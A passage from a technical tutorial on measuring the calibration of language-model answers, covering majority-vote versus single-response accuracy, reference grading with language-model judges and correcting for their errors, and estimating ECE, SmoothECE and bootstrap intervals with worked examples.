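The estimators so far cover only how often a model gives its top answer. Measuring calibration also requires judging whether answers are correct. Whether the most common answer is correct is a different question from whether a randomly drawn response is correct, and the two are easy to confuse.

The model described near the start gives the correct answer in 60% of its responses to every question, so a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated for its single responses. But its most common answer over unlimited samples is always correct, so the same confidence is 0.4 too low for that answer.

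With a limited number of responses, the most common answer is right between 60% and 100% of the time. Suppose the other 0.4 is all on one wrong answer and we use the same-sample estimator:

| Responses per question | Most common answer right | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.60 | −0.32 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 |

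Changing only the number of responses takes the model from badly overconfident to badly underconfident. After the first row, most of the change comes from higher accuracy, because voting over more responses selects the correct answer more reliably. A published ECE for sampled answers therefore needs to come with the number of responses per question.

At most confidence levels, a model can't be calibrated for both its top answer and single responses. Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.7 on every question and is right on 70% of them, so the model is calibrated for its top answer. When the top answer is right, a single response is right with probability 0.7. When the top answer is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.3. Overall, a single response is right between 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and 49% + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If we assign a confidence of 0.7 to single responses,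 the model is therefore overconfident by at least 0.12. In general, for a top-answer probability $c$ of 0.5 or more, the smallest possible gap is $(2c-1)(1-c)$, which is zero only at 0.5 and 1.

More sampling helps only if the correct answer is already the model's most likely answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines the *vote margin* as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. With more samples, the vote converges on the correct answer if this margin is positive and on a wrong answer if it is negative. The standardized margin measures how easily we can tell which answer leads, but it has no sign indicating whether that answer is correct, and a wrong answer can have a clear lead. *CITE* (2026) similarly offers a statistical guarantee that a given answer is the model's most frequent one, and distinguishes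 this from a guarantee that the answer is correct.

When a wrong answer leads, adding samples makes the vote pick it more reliably, but the average same-sample share falls toward the answer's true probability, just as it does for a right answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that more samples make a leading wrong answer look more certain, but this applies only to the vote, not to the confidence.

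Bahuguna measured both kinds of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. He drew at least 64 responses per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Single responses were right 34.2% of the time, and the most common of 64 responses was right 36.9% of the time. But voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions, by up to 47 percentage points, and raised it by as much as 66 points on others. Calibration depends on which questions the model answers correctly at each level of confidence. Voting changes this, so the two measures aren't interchangeable even when overall accuracy is similar.

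Scoring single responses instead of the top answer can also change how informative the confidence appears. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 responses that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. For the smallest model on GPQA Diamond, the top answer's share of the responses to a question had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the share of responses that were correct and 0.21 with whether the top answer was correct. For the mid-sized model with step-by-step reasoning, the order was reversed, at 0.54 and 0.38.

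Ding treats the correctness of the top answer as the main outcome, because a system that takes a vote returns that answer. Most chatbot users see only one response, so the accuracy of single responses is more relevant to them, even if the confidence is estimated from many samples.

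## Grading the top answer against a reference

Each question now has a top answer and a confidence. To compute the ECE, we also need to know whether the top answer is correct, which for free text means deciding whether it has the same meaning as the reference answer. Some evaluators still compare strings, but many now use a grader, usually another language model. A grader that rejects too many correct answers makes a calibrated model look overconfident, and one that accepts too many wrong answers can hide overconfidence.

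### Why string matching rejects correct answers

One reference answer in Band and colleagues' biomedical tests is "hormone receptor-positive, human epidermal growth factor receptor 2-negative". The top answer for that question was "hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer patients". A biologist would accept this answer, because HER2 is the standard abbreviation of "human epidermal growth factor receptor 2", but it fails exact match.

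Softer string measures count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision P is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the usual score is 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.29 and would count as wrong under a common cutoff of 0.5. If the reference were "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" would share five of its six words and pass with a score of 0.83.

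Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven methods of grading answers against a reference with human judgments of 450 answers, each labeled by four people. Language-model graders agreed best with the human judgments. ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1 came second. It is unaffected by the length of the answer, but a response can pass by listing several wrong answers next to the right one. The usual ROUGE-L score was very sensitive to the cutoff, and the best cutoff differed between datasets.

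### What the grader reads and decides

Band and colleagues give the grader the question, the reference answer, the top answer and a few worked examples, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent. They found Claude 2 reliable enough for trivia. For science and biomedicine they switched to Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, because judging answers like the HER2 one requires some knowledge of the field.

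Like an equivalence judge, the grader needs the question, but it shouldn't see the rest of the response. Suppose a response gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 40%. A grader that reads all of it may find the reference answer, "Canberra", and accept the response even though the top answer is Sydney. Hiding the confidence is also safer, since a grader might be more lenient with an answer that sounds sure. The *Humanity's Last Exam* judge has to see the confidence, because its task includes extracting it.

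Graders also differ in the verdicts they can give. The prompt that Wei and colleagues wrote for their short factual questions has three:

- **Correct:** the answer contains everything in the reference answer and contradicts none of it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- **Not attempted:** the answer leaves out some or all of the reference answer but doesn't contradict it.

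Most other graders have only two verdicts, so their treatment of borderline answers depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) test models on questions about Korean fire-safety law, with the fire agency's official replies as references. Their grader, GPT-4o, returns 1 if an answer is "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official reply, and 0 otherwise. The word "sufficiently" leaves the grader to decide how much an answer may omit.

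Several graders can also vote. For questions about scientific papers, *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses five different language models as graders and counts an answer as correct if at least three accept it. If each grader were wrong on 12% of answers, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong on only 1.4%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a vague reference answer can mislead all five at once.

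### Rounding, units and partial answers

Wei and colleagues' prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120,000, then 115,000 and 124,000 are correct because both round to it, while 113,000 is incorrect. The tolerance therefore depends on how many significant figures the dataset's author gave. For example, an answer of 9.8 is incorrect if the reference is 9.81, even though 9.81 would be correct if the reference were 9.8.

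The grouping step needs the same tolerance, or it will put 115,000 and 124,000 in different classes although the grader accepts both.

Grading also requires a decision about units. If the reference is "5 km", then "5,000 m" is correct and "5 miles" is wrong, but a bare "5" is correct only if the question asks for kilometers. The extraction step has to keep the units so that the grader can tell these answers apart.

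Partial answers can change the result more. If the reference is "August 1, 1990", the answer "1990" is true but incomplete. Yu and colleagues tell their graders to reject incomplete answers, whereas Wei and colleagues' prompt would call this one "not attempted". Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 100 questions and gives 70 complete answers, 10 partial ones and 20 wrong ones:

| Treatment of partial answers | Accuracy | ECE |
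|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0 |
| Incorrect | 70% | 0.10 |
| Not attempted, and left out | 78% | 0.02 |

None of these is the true ECE. Accepting partial answers is fair if the model was 80% sure of the year alone, but not if the question asked for the exact date. Some evaluators give partial credit instead, which requires a different definition of calibration.

### Wrong and incomplete references

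Even a perfect grader marks a correct answer wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of a dataset's references are wrong and a model is right on 90% of the questions at a confidence of 0.9. If the errors are spread evenly and no wrong answer happens to match a wrong reference, the model's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and it looks overconfident by 0.045. A model that is right 99% of the time at a confidence of 0.99 would have a measured accuracy of about 94% and an ECE of about 0.05, due entirely to the wrong references.

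Other reference answers are correct but incomplete. One science question in Band and colleagues' tests asks what elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals are called, and the reference answer is "metalloids". Their calibrated model gave "metalloids" 70% and "semimetals" 20%. Some authors use the two words for the same elements, so a model that put "semimetals" first might deserve credit even though its answer doesn't match the reference.

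References can also go out of date. South Korea reorganized its fire-safety code in 2022, but Chae and colleagues found that search engines often still ranked the old code first, so they used the law as it stood on April 30, 2025. A question whose answer can change needs a date for the same reason.

Comparing a grader with people doesn't reveal these errors if the people also treat the reference as the standard. Someone has to check the references against an independent source. A fair audit checks both the questions on which the grader rejected a strong model's confident answer and a sample of those on which it accepted the answer. Wrong references are probably common in the first group, but checking only that group finds only the errors that make the model look overconfident.

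### How often graders agree with people

Agreement is nearly perfect when the answers are whole numbers and clearly lower when they are explanations:

| Answers | Standard of comparison | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers in school mathematics | Fixed rules | 70,431 responses | 99.31% |
| Explanations of fire-safety law | Two of the researchers | Answers from GPT-4o | 88.3% |
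| Free responses on computer architecture | Experts in the field | 100 questions, ten models | 85.48% |

The mathematics figure comes from Park and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as the grader. It accepted 351 responses that the rules rejected and rejected 132 that the rules accepted. The rules were probably wrong in most of these cases, as the extraction failures described earlier suggest. However, the comparison covers only the 227 of 339 questions that have whole-number answers, and only responses from which the rules could extract a number. The 99.31% therefore excludes the other 112 questions, whose answers, such as fractions and formulas, are harder to grade because the grader has to recognize equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5.

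The computer architecture figure is from *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on the design of processors and memory systems. Two human experts agreed with each other on 90.75% of verdicts, so the grader's 85.48% agreement with the experts understates its accuracy. If both experts make errors at the same rate $e$, independently and equally in both directions, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which gives an error rate of about 5%. On the same assumptions, the grader's error rate is about 11%, lower than the 14.5% of verdicts on which it disagreed with the experts.

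Chae and colleagues break their comparison down by type of error, which matters more for calibration than the overall agreement:

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader was much stricter than the people, putting accuracy at 62.1% compared with their 72.0%. Many of the correct answers it rejected were more detailed than a short official reply, and others were consistent with the reply but less specific. The few wrong answers it accepted tended to be generic and leave out a necessary name, such as the responsible ministry's.

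Some agreement would occur by chance. If the grader and the people had given "right" and "wrong" at these rates but independently, they would have agreed 55.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement they covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.883 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} = 0.74.$$

The two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. Band and colleagues found kappas of 0.74 to 0.75 between Claude 2 and crowdworkers on about 1,000 trivia questions, and 0.76 to 0.85 between crowdworkers on a 5% sample. The crowdworkers had to find the top answer in a paragraph before judging it, so some of the disagreement came from finding the answer rather than grading it.

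In the fire-safety comparison, GPT-4o graded its own answers and was still harsher than the human graders. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out favoritism, because GPT-4o may have been harsher still with other models' answers. Grading against a reference answer probably leaves less room for favoritism than asking which of two responses is better. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade its own answers, but they didn't tell it which model had written them. Using a grader from another developer is a simple extra precaution.

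### How grader errors change the reliability diagram

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* $t$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The fire-safety grader had $s$ = 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and $t$ = 27.1/28.0 = 0.968. If a fraction $a$ of the answers in a bin are truly right, the grader accepts a fraction $s$ of those and a fraction $1-t$ of the rest, so the accuracy we observe is on average

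$$a_{\text{obs}} = s\,a + (1-t)(1-a).$$

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model meets this grader:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Observed accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | Underconfident by 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | Overconfident by 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Overconfident by 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | Overconfident by 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | Overconfident by 0.13 |

With equal numbers of answers in the five bins, the ECE is 0.06 when it should be zero. On the reliability diagram, the diagonal becomes a flatter line that rises from $1-t$ = 0.03 at zero confidence to $s$ = 0.85 at full confidence. A reader who didn't know about the grader's errors would see a model that is too sure of its most confident answers.

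Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the accuracy at which the two kinds of error cancel:

$$a = \frac{1-t}{(1-s)+(1-t)}.$$

Below this value the observed accuracy is too high, and above it the observed accuracy is too low. The value for the fire-safety grader is 0.18, so that grader understates accuracy over most of the range. Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient grader, with $s$ = 0.9 and $t$ = 0.7, whose value is 0.75.

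That lenient grader can make a badly calibrated model look perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 50% of the questions to which it assigns a confidence of 0.6. The grader accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of its answers, which matches the model's confidence and hides its overconfidence of 0.10.

The relative importance of $s$ and $t$ also depends on how hard the test is. When a model is right 95% of the time, there are few wrong answers to accept by mistake, so nearly all the distortion comes from imperfect sensitivity. When it is right 5% of the time, specificity matters most. A grader validated on an easy dataset may therefore have been tested on very few wrong answers.

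### Correcting for a known error rate

If we know $s$ and $t$, we can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. For the fire-safety grader, with an observed accuracy of 0.768, the formula gives (0.768 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.736/0.818 = 0.90, the true value in the last row of the table above. To measure calibration, we have to correct the accuracy in every bin before taking the gap between accuracy and confidence, because correcting only the overall accuracy leaves the ECE unchanged.

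The formula requires $s + t$ to be above 1. At exactly 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts give no information about whether an answer is right. The corrected accuracy can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the fire-safety grader, an observed accuracy of 0.90 gives a corrected accuracy of 1.06, which we have to lower to 1.

In practice we estimate $s$ and $t$ from a set of answers that both people and the grader have judged. Let $n$ be the number of answers in the bin that only the grader has judged, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in the human-labeled set. The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

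$$\text{Var}(\hat{a}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{a_{\text{obs}}(1-a_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-\hat{a})^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0} + \hat{a}^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+t-1)^2}.$$

The first term comes from sampling noise in the observed accuracy, and the other two come from not knowing $t$ and $s$ exactly. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Suppose the bin at a confidence of 0.9 holds 200 answers and people have labeled 100 answers from the whole dataset, 72 right and 28 wrong. The corrected accuracy is then 0.90 ± 0.12. If people had graded all 200 answers in the bin without mistakes, the interval would be 0.90 ± 0.04.

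With the same 100 labels, the interval can't shrink below ± 0.09, however many answers in the bin are graded. Lee and colleagues improve the interval for small samples by adding a few imaginary answers to each count. They also suggest labeling a pilot set of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In a bin with high accuracy, the right answers usually contribute more, because the $s$ term is weighted by $\hat{a}^2$.

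*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the accuracy without estimating $s$ and $t$. On the labeled answers, it takes the grader's accuracy minus the accuracy according to the human labels, then subtracts that difference from the grader's accuracy on the unlabeled answers. In the fire-safety comparison, the difference is 62.1 − 72.0 = −9.9 points, so we would add 9.9 points to the grader's accuracy on the unlabeled answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance in large samples than the correction based on $s$ and $t$. A tuned version also scales the grader's contribution by a factor chosen to minimize the variance, so a poor grader has little influence on the estimate.

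Suppose people label 100 answers from the 0.9 bin itself, 90 of them right, and the grader alone judges another 200. The formulas in the paper give these intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with $s$ and $t$ | ± 0.11 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 0.09 |
| Human labels only | ± 0.06 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 0.05 |

Here the grader adds almost nothing to the human labels, and two of the methods that use it do worse than using the labels alone. The correction with $s$ and $t$ becomes a better option when there aren't enough labels for each bin, because one labeled set can be used for all the bins.

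Prediction-powered inference can't share labels between bins in this way. Chen and colleagues assume that the labeled answers are a random sample from the same population as the unlabeled ones, and Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the populations differ. The bins of a calibration measurement differ in accuracy by design. Adding 9.9 points to every bin would correct too little at a confidence of 0.9, where the fire-safety grader understates accuracy by 13 points, and would shift the estimate in the wrong direction at 0.1, where the grader overstates accuracy by one point.

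### When grader errors depend on confidence or length

Sharing labels between bins works only if $s$ and $t$ are the same in all of them. They often differ, because the same features of an answer can affect both its confidence and its chance of passing the grader.

Santilli and colleagues demonstrated this with response length, in an experiment covering eight measures of uncertainty, four models and four datasets. Longer answers get lower confidence when it is based on the probability of the string, and they also get lower ROUGE-L scores. When the researchers used the two together, string probability seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones better than it really did. Length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, competed well with serious methods under several string-based and similarity-based graders but came last under language-model graders.

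They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random grader errors pull every method's AUROC toward 0.5, the value for guessing, without favoring any method. Grader errors are a bigger problem for the ECE, because it compares accuracy directly with confidence. Even random errors distort it, as in the fire-safety example, and errors that depend on confidence also invalidate the correction.

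Suppose a calibrated model gives 500 short answers at a confidence of 0.9 and 500 long answers at 0.6. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% of the right short answers and 25% of the right long ones. Over all the right answers its sensitivity is 0.87, and we use that value to correct both bins:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Sensitivity in the bin | Observed accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
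|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The corrected overall accuracy is 75%, which is right. But the ECE, which should be zero, only drops from 0.098 to 0.083, and the model now seems underconfident on short answers and overconfident on long ones. The confidences also look more informative than they are, because the corrected accuracies of the two bins differ by 0.47 instead of 0.30.

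Language-model graders depend less on length, but they may respond to vocabulary or style. Santilli and colleagues mention this as a possible problem when the confidence is also stated in words. They also warn against using one model both as the grader and as part of the confidence measure, which is easy to do by accident with sampled answers. If the equivalence judge wrongly treats Seattle and Tacoma as the same answer, it raises the confidence to 1.0, and if it also does the grading, it accepts "Tacoma" when the reference is "Seattle". The question then contributes the pair (1, 1), which looks like perfect calibration. Using a different model as the grader, with the same written rules, keeps the level of detail consistent and makes such shared errors less likely.

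Park and colleagues show how to check for errors that vary with length. Their models wrote much longer responses when they reasoned before answering, and agreement between the grader and the rules was half a percentage point lower for those responses. But among responses with an unambiguous final answer, agreement was almost identical for the two groups, at 99.958% and 99.953%, so the drop came from the extraction rules and not from the grader.

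The same comparison works for confidence if people label some answers at every confidence level. If the grader's sensitivity in a bin is near 0.85, estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 200 correct answers, so ten bins would need about 2,000. With fewer labels, we can compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity between two groups, high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If either measure clearly differs, we should correct each group separately or use the human labels instead.

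## Computing the calibration error and its uncertainty

Once every question has a confidence and a correctness label, computing the ECE takes a few lines of code. Even with perfect labels, the result can be too high because of chance, or too low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. Small choices in the code can also change it.

### Chance alone produces error

If a perfectly calibrated model answers 50 questions at a confidence of 0.5, each answer has an even chance of being right, but exactly 25 are right only 11% of the time. Otherwise, accuracy differs from 0.5, and the ECE counts the difference as error whether accuracy is too high or too low. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.056. Adding more questions reduces this gap, but drawing more responses per question doesn't.

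For a bin with $n_m$ questions and a true accuracy of $a$, the average gap due to chance is approximately

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_m}}.$$

If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over ten bins of equal size, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ questions:

| Questions | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.045 |
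| 2,000 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |

Doubling the number of bins multiplies these values by about 1.4. An ECE from a few hundred questions is therefore not comparable with one from 10,000, even if everything else is the same.

Chance error is smaller when most confidences are close to 1, but it doesn't disappear. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier. They drew a million datasets of 200 images each, and the ECE with 15 bins was systematically well above zero. They also found this bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. When a bin's true gap is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the effects roughly cancel, but when the true gap is zero, chance can only raise the measured gap. Small test sets therefore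 inflate the ECE of well-calibrated models the most.

### Wide bins hide error

Using fewer bins reduces chance error but can hide real error. Merging bins hides error only when it combines overconfident and underconfident answers. Putting all the answers from the first section's hundred-question example in a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.06. Merging only the bins at 0.95 and 0.65 would leave it at 0.10, since neither is underconfident.

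Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error but can be much smaller. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In that case, the model is overconfident half the time and underconfident the other half within each bin, so the errors cancel.

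They also measured the calibration of an image classifier on 25,000 images, after adjusting its confidences with a standard correction method. With 15 bins, the estimated calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

The best number of bins balances hidden error against chance error. Roelofs and colleagues found that this number grows with the size of the test set, but it also depends on the true relation between confidence and accuracy, which is what we are trying to measure. A practical check is to repeat the calculation with 5, 10 and 20 bins. If the ECE hardly changes, the choice matters little. If it rises with the number of bins, the extra bins may be revealing hidden error or adding chance error, and a correction for chance can help tell the two apart.

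### Confidences that fall on a bin edge

With ten sampled responses per question, the confidence can only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Ten bins of equal width have edges at these same values, so every possible confidence lies on an edge, and the code needs a rule for which bin to put it in.

Every value gets its own bin if each bin includes its upper edge, but 0.9 and 1.0 share the last bin if each bin includes its lower edge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets all of them right, and answers another 100 with a confidence of 1.0 and gets 90 right. With separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10. With a shared bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero.

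Rounding in standard floating-point arithmetic can cause similar merges. For example, 3 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so code that computes the edges by multiplication and includes each bin's lower edge will put 0.3 in the same bin as 0.2.

With 50 responses per question, one in five possible confidence values lies on a bin edge, and sampling noise moves many confidences across an edge. If a model gives its top answer with a probability of exactly 0.9, that answer's share of the 50 responses is below 0.9 in 38% of cases and above 0.9 in 43%. Wang and colleagues, who use ten equal-width bins, bound the difference between the ECE computed from samples and the ECE with unlimited samples. Their bound includes twice the probability that a confidence lands in the wrong bin.

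With ten responses, the simplest solution is to give each possible value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, consider this reasonable whenever a forecaster uses only a few probabilities, as in Finnish rain forecasts that were all multiples of 10%. Stated confidences that are nearly all multiples of 5% or 10% can be binned the same way.

### Equal widths or equal counts

When there are too many distinct confidence values to give each its own bin, we can make the bins equally wide or give each the same number of questions. Equal-width bins are easy to read, but if a model is usually confident, most of its answers may fall in the top bin and only a handful in each of the others. Averaging over the range of confidence values in the top bin can hide calibration error, and the estimates for the other bins are noisy.

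Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates with every binning method they tested. Their data came from image classifiers, which produce a continuous range of confidences. Language models often give many answers the same confidence, and equal-count bins may split those answers up. Suppose a model gives 600 of 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them in the long run. If these answers share one bin, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.010 between their confidence and accuracy. Ten equal-count bins split them into six groups of 100, and the average gap in each group is 0.024.

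If the code leaves tied answers in their original order, the way they are split between bins may follow the order of the dataset. One bin might then contain mostly history questions and another mostly chemistry. It is better to keep answers with identical confidences in the same bin and accept bins of slightly different sizes.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of equal-count bins automatically. Their *sweep* starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They tested it by using it to choose among three methods of correcting the confidences of ten image classifiers. Choosing by the sweep gave the best method for seven classifiers, while choosing by the standard binned error gave the best method for three.

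The sweep assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones. This is doubtful for some stated confidences, such as o3's on *Humanity's Last Exam*. For these, the sweep may stop at two or three wide bins, which can hide a large error.

### Root-mean-square error and debiased estimates

The RMS error is always at least as large as the ECE computed from the same bins, and the two are equal only if every bin has the same gap. In the hundred-question example, the RMS error is 0.134 and the ECE is 0.10, so an RMS error from one paper isn't comparable to an ECE from another. Roelofs and colleagues prefer the squared form because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm.

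Squaring also makes it easier to correct for chance. The average squared chance gap in a bin is exactly $a(1-a)/n_m$, which we can estimate from the observed accuracy and subtract. Kumar and colleagues analyze this *debiased* estimator, which comes from meteorology:

$$\widehat{\text{error}^2} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right].$$

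Applied to the hundred-question example, it gives:

| Confidence | Questions | Squared gap | Correction | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.0400 | 0.0048 | 0.0141 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 0 | 0.0058 | −0.0023 |
| 0.35 | 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0130 | −0.0006 |

The sum is 0.0111, and its square root is 0.106, down from 0.134. The gap of 0.10 in the third bin is no larger than we would expect by chance with 20 questions, so that bin no longer adds to the error. For a well-calibrated model the sum can be negative, in which case it has no real square root. We can then report zero, as long as we also give the negative value.

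The ECE has no equally simple correction, because the chance part of an absolute gap depends on the size of the true gap. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate the ECE many times, each time drawing a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution centered on the observed accuracy. They estimate the bias as the average simulated ECE minus the observed ECE. In the example, the simulated ECE averages 0.129, so the estimated bias is 0.029 and the corrected ECE is 0.071.

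They call this method a heuristic and offer no proof, but in tests on two image datasets it came much closer than the uncorrected ECE to the value from the full dataset. The advantage was largest with few images or many bins. Neither correction recovers error hidden by wide bins, so both work best with more bins than we would otherwise risk using.

### SmoothECE

The ECE can also change abruptly when the confidences barely change. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 each and 50 are right, so the ECE is zero. If we raise the confidence of the right answers to 0.501 and lower that of the wrong ones to 0.499, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups. Each group's confidence now differs from its accuracy by 0.499, so the ECE is 0.499. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, work out exactly when such jumps occur.

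Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid them by replacing the bins with a moving weighted average. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, their *SmoothECE* averages the differences between correctness $y_i$ (1 or 0) and confidence $c_i$, giving the most weight to answers with confidences near $t$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

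The weights $K_\sigma$, called the kernel, follow a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is called the kernel width. The curve is reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. Overconfident and underconfident answers cancel if their confidences are close together relative to $\sigma$. With a kernel width of 0.05, moving the confidences from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 raises the SmoothECE only from zero to 0.008. In the hundred-question example, the confidences are far enough apart that almost nothing cancels, so the SmoothECE is 0.10, the same as the ECE.

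Widening the kernel never increases the SmoothECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to choose the width automatically, as the one value at which the SmoothECE equals the width. Nakkiran and colleagues instead fix the width at 0.05 for every model and dataset, which makes the results easier to interpret and to compare with an ordinary ECE.

The fixed width slightly weakens the mathematical guarantee, which concerns the *distance from calibration* $d$. This is the smallest average change in the confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, it is only 0.001, because moving them all back to 0.5 is enough. For any width,

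$$d - \sigma \;\le\; \text{smECE}_\sigma \;\le\; \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right) d.$$

At a width of 0.05, the SmoothECE is at least $d - 0.05$ and at most $21d$, where $d$ is the distance from calibration. If the SmoothECE is 0.02, then $d$ is between about 0.001 and 0.07. A model with a SmoothECE near zero therefore cannot be badly miscalibrated, but the bounds are too loose to rank two models with values of 0.02 and 0.03.

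SmoothECE doesn't remove chance error either. With a width of 0.05, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences still scores an average of about 0.033 on 500 questions and 0.007 on the 10,000 that Nakkiran and colleagues use for their larger datasets. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes SmoothECE from another measure called "Smooth ECE", which has a fixed width of 0.01 and smooths the correctness labels instead of the differences.

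### Bootstrap intervals

A *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of questions. We draw $n$ questions at random with replacement from a test set of $n$, so some appear several times and others not at all. We compute the ECE on the new set and repeat the process, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

We have to draw whole questions with all their responses, not individual responses. We learn a lot about the model's confidence on a question from fifty responses, but we get only one top answer that is right or wrong. If a model's top answer is right on 65 of 100 questions, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about ±9 points. If we treated its 5,000 responses as 5,000 independent questions, the interval would shrink to ±1.3 points even though we had no new evidence. For the same reason, if several questions are about one document,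 we should draw whole documents.

To compare two models or two methods, we should apply both to the same resampled questions and compute the difference. A question that is hard for both then affects both results, and much of the noise cancels. Wang and colleagues compared their two confidence estimators this way on 15 model-benchmark pairs. The interval for the difference in ECE excluded zero in 11 pairs. The other four were all on PopQA, where only 466 questions had results from every model.

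Bootstrap intervals for the ECE are too high, because each resampled set adds chance error to the error already in the data. If a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.045 on 500 questions, its bootstrap values average about 0.06. None of them is zero, so the interval excludes the model's true ECE, which is zero.

A simulation can test whether the observed ECE is consistent with perfect calibration. We keep each question's confidence, mark its answer right at random with that probability, compute the ECE, and repeat. With the confidences from the hundred-question example, the simulated ECE averages 0.05 and is at least 0.10 in about 5% of runs. The observed ECE of 0.10 is therefore only moderate evidence of miscalibration.

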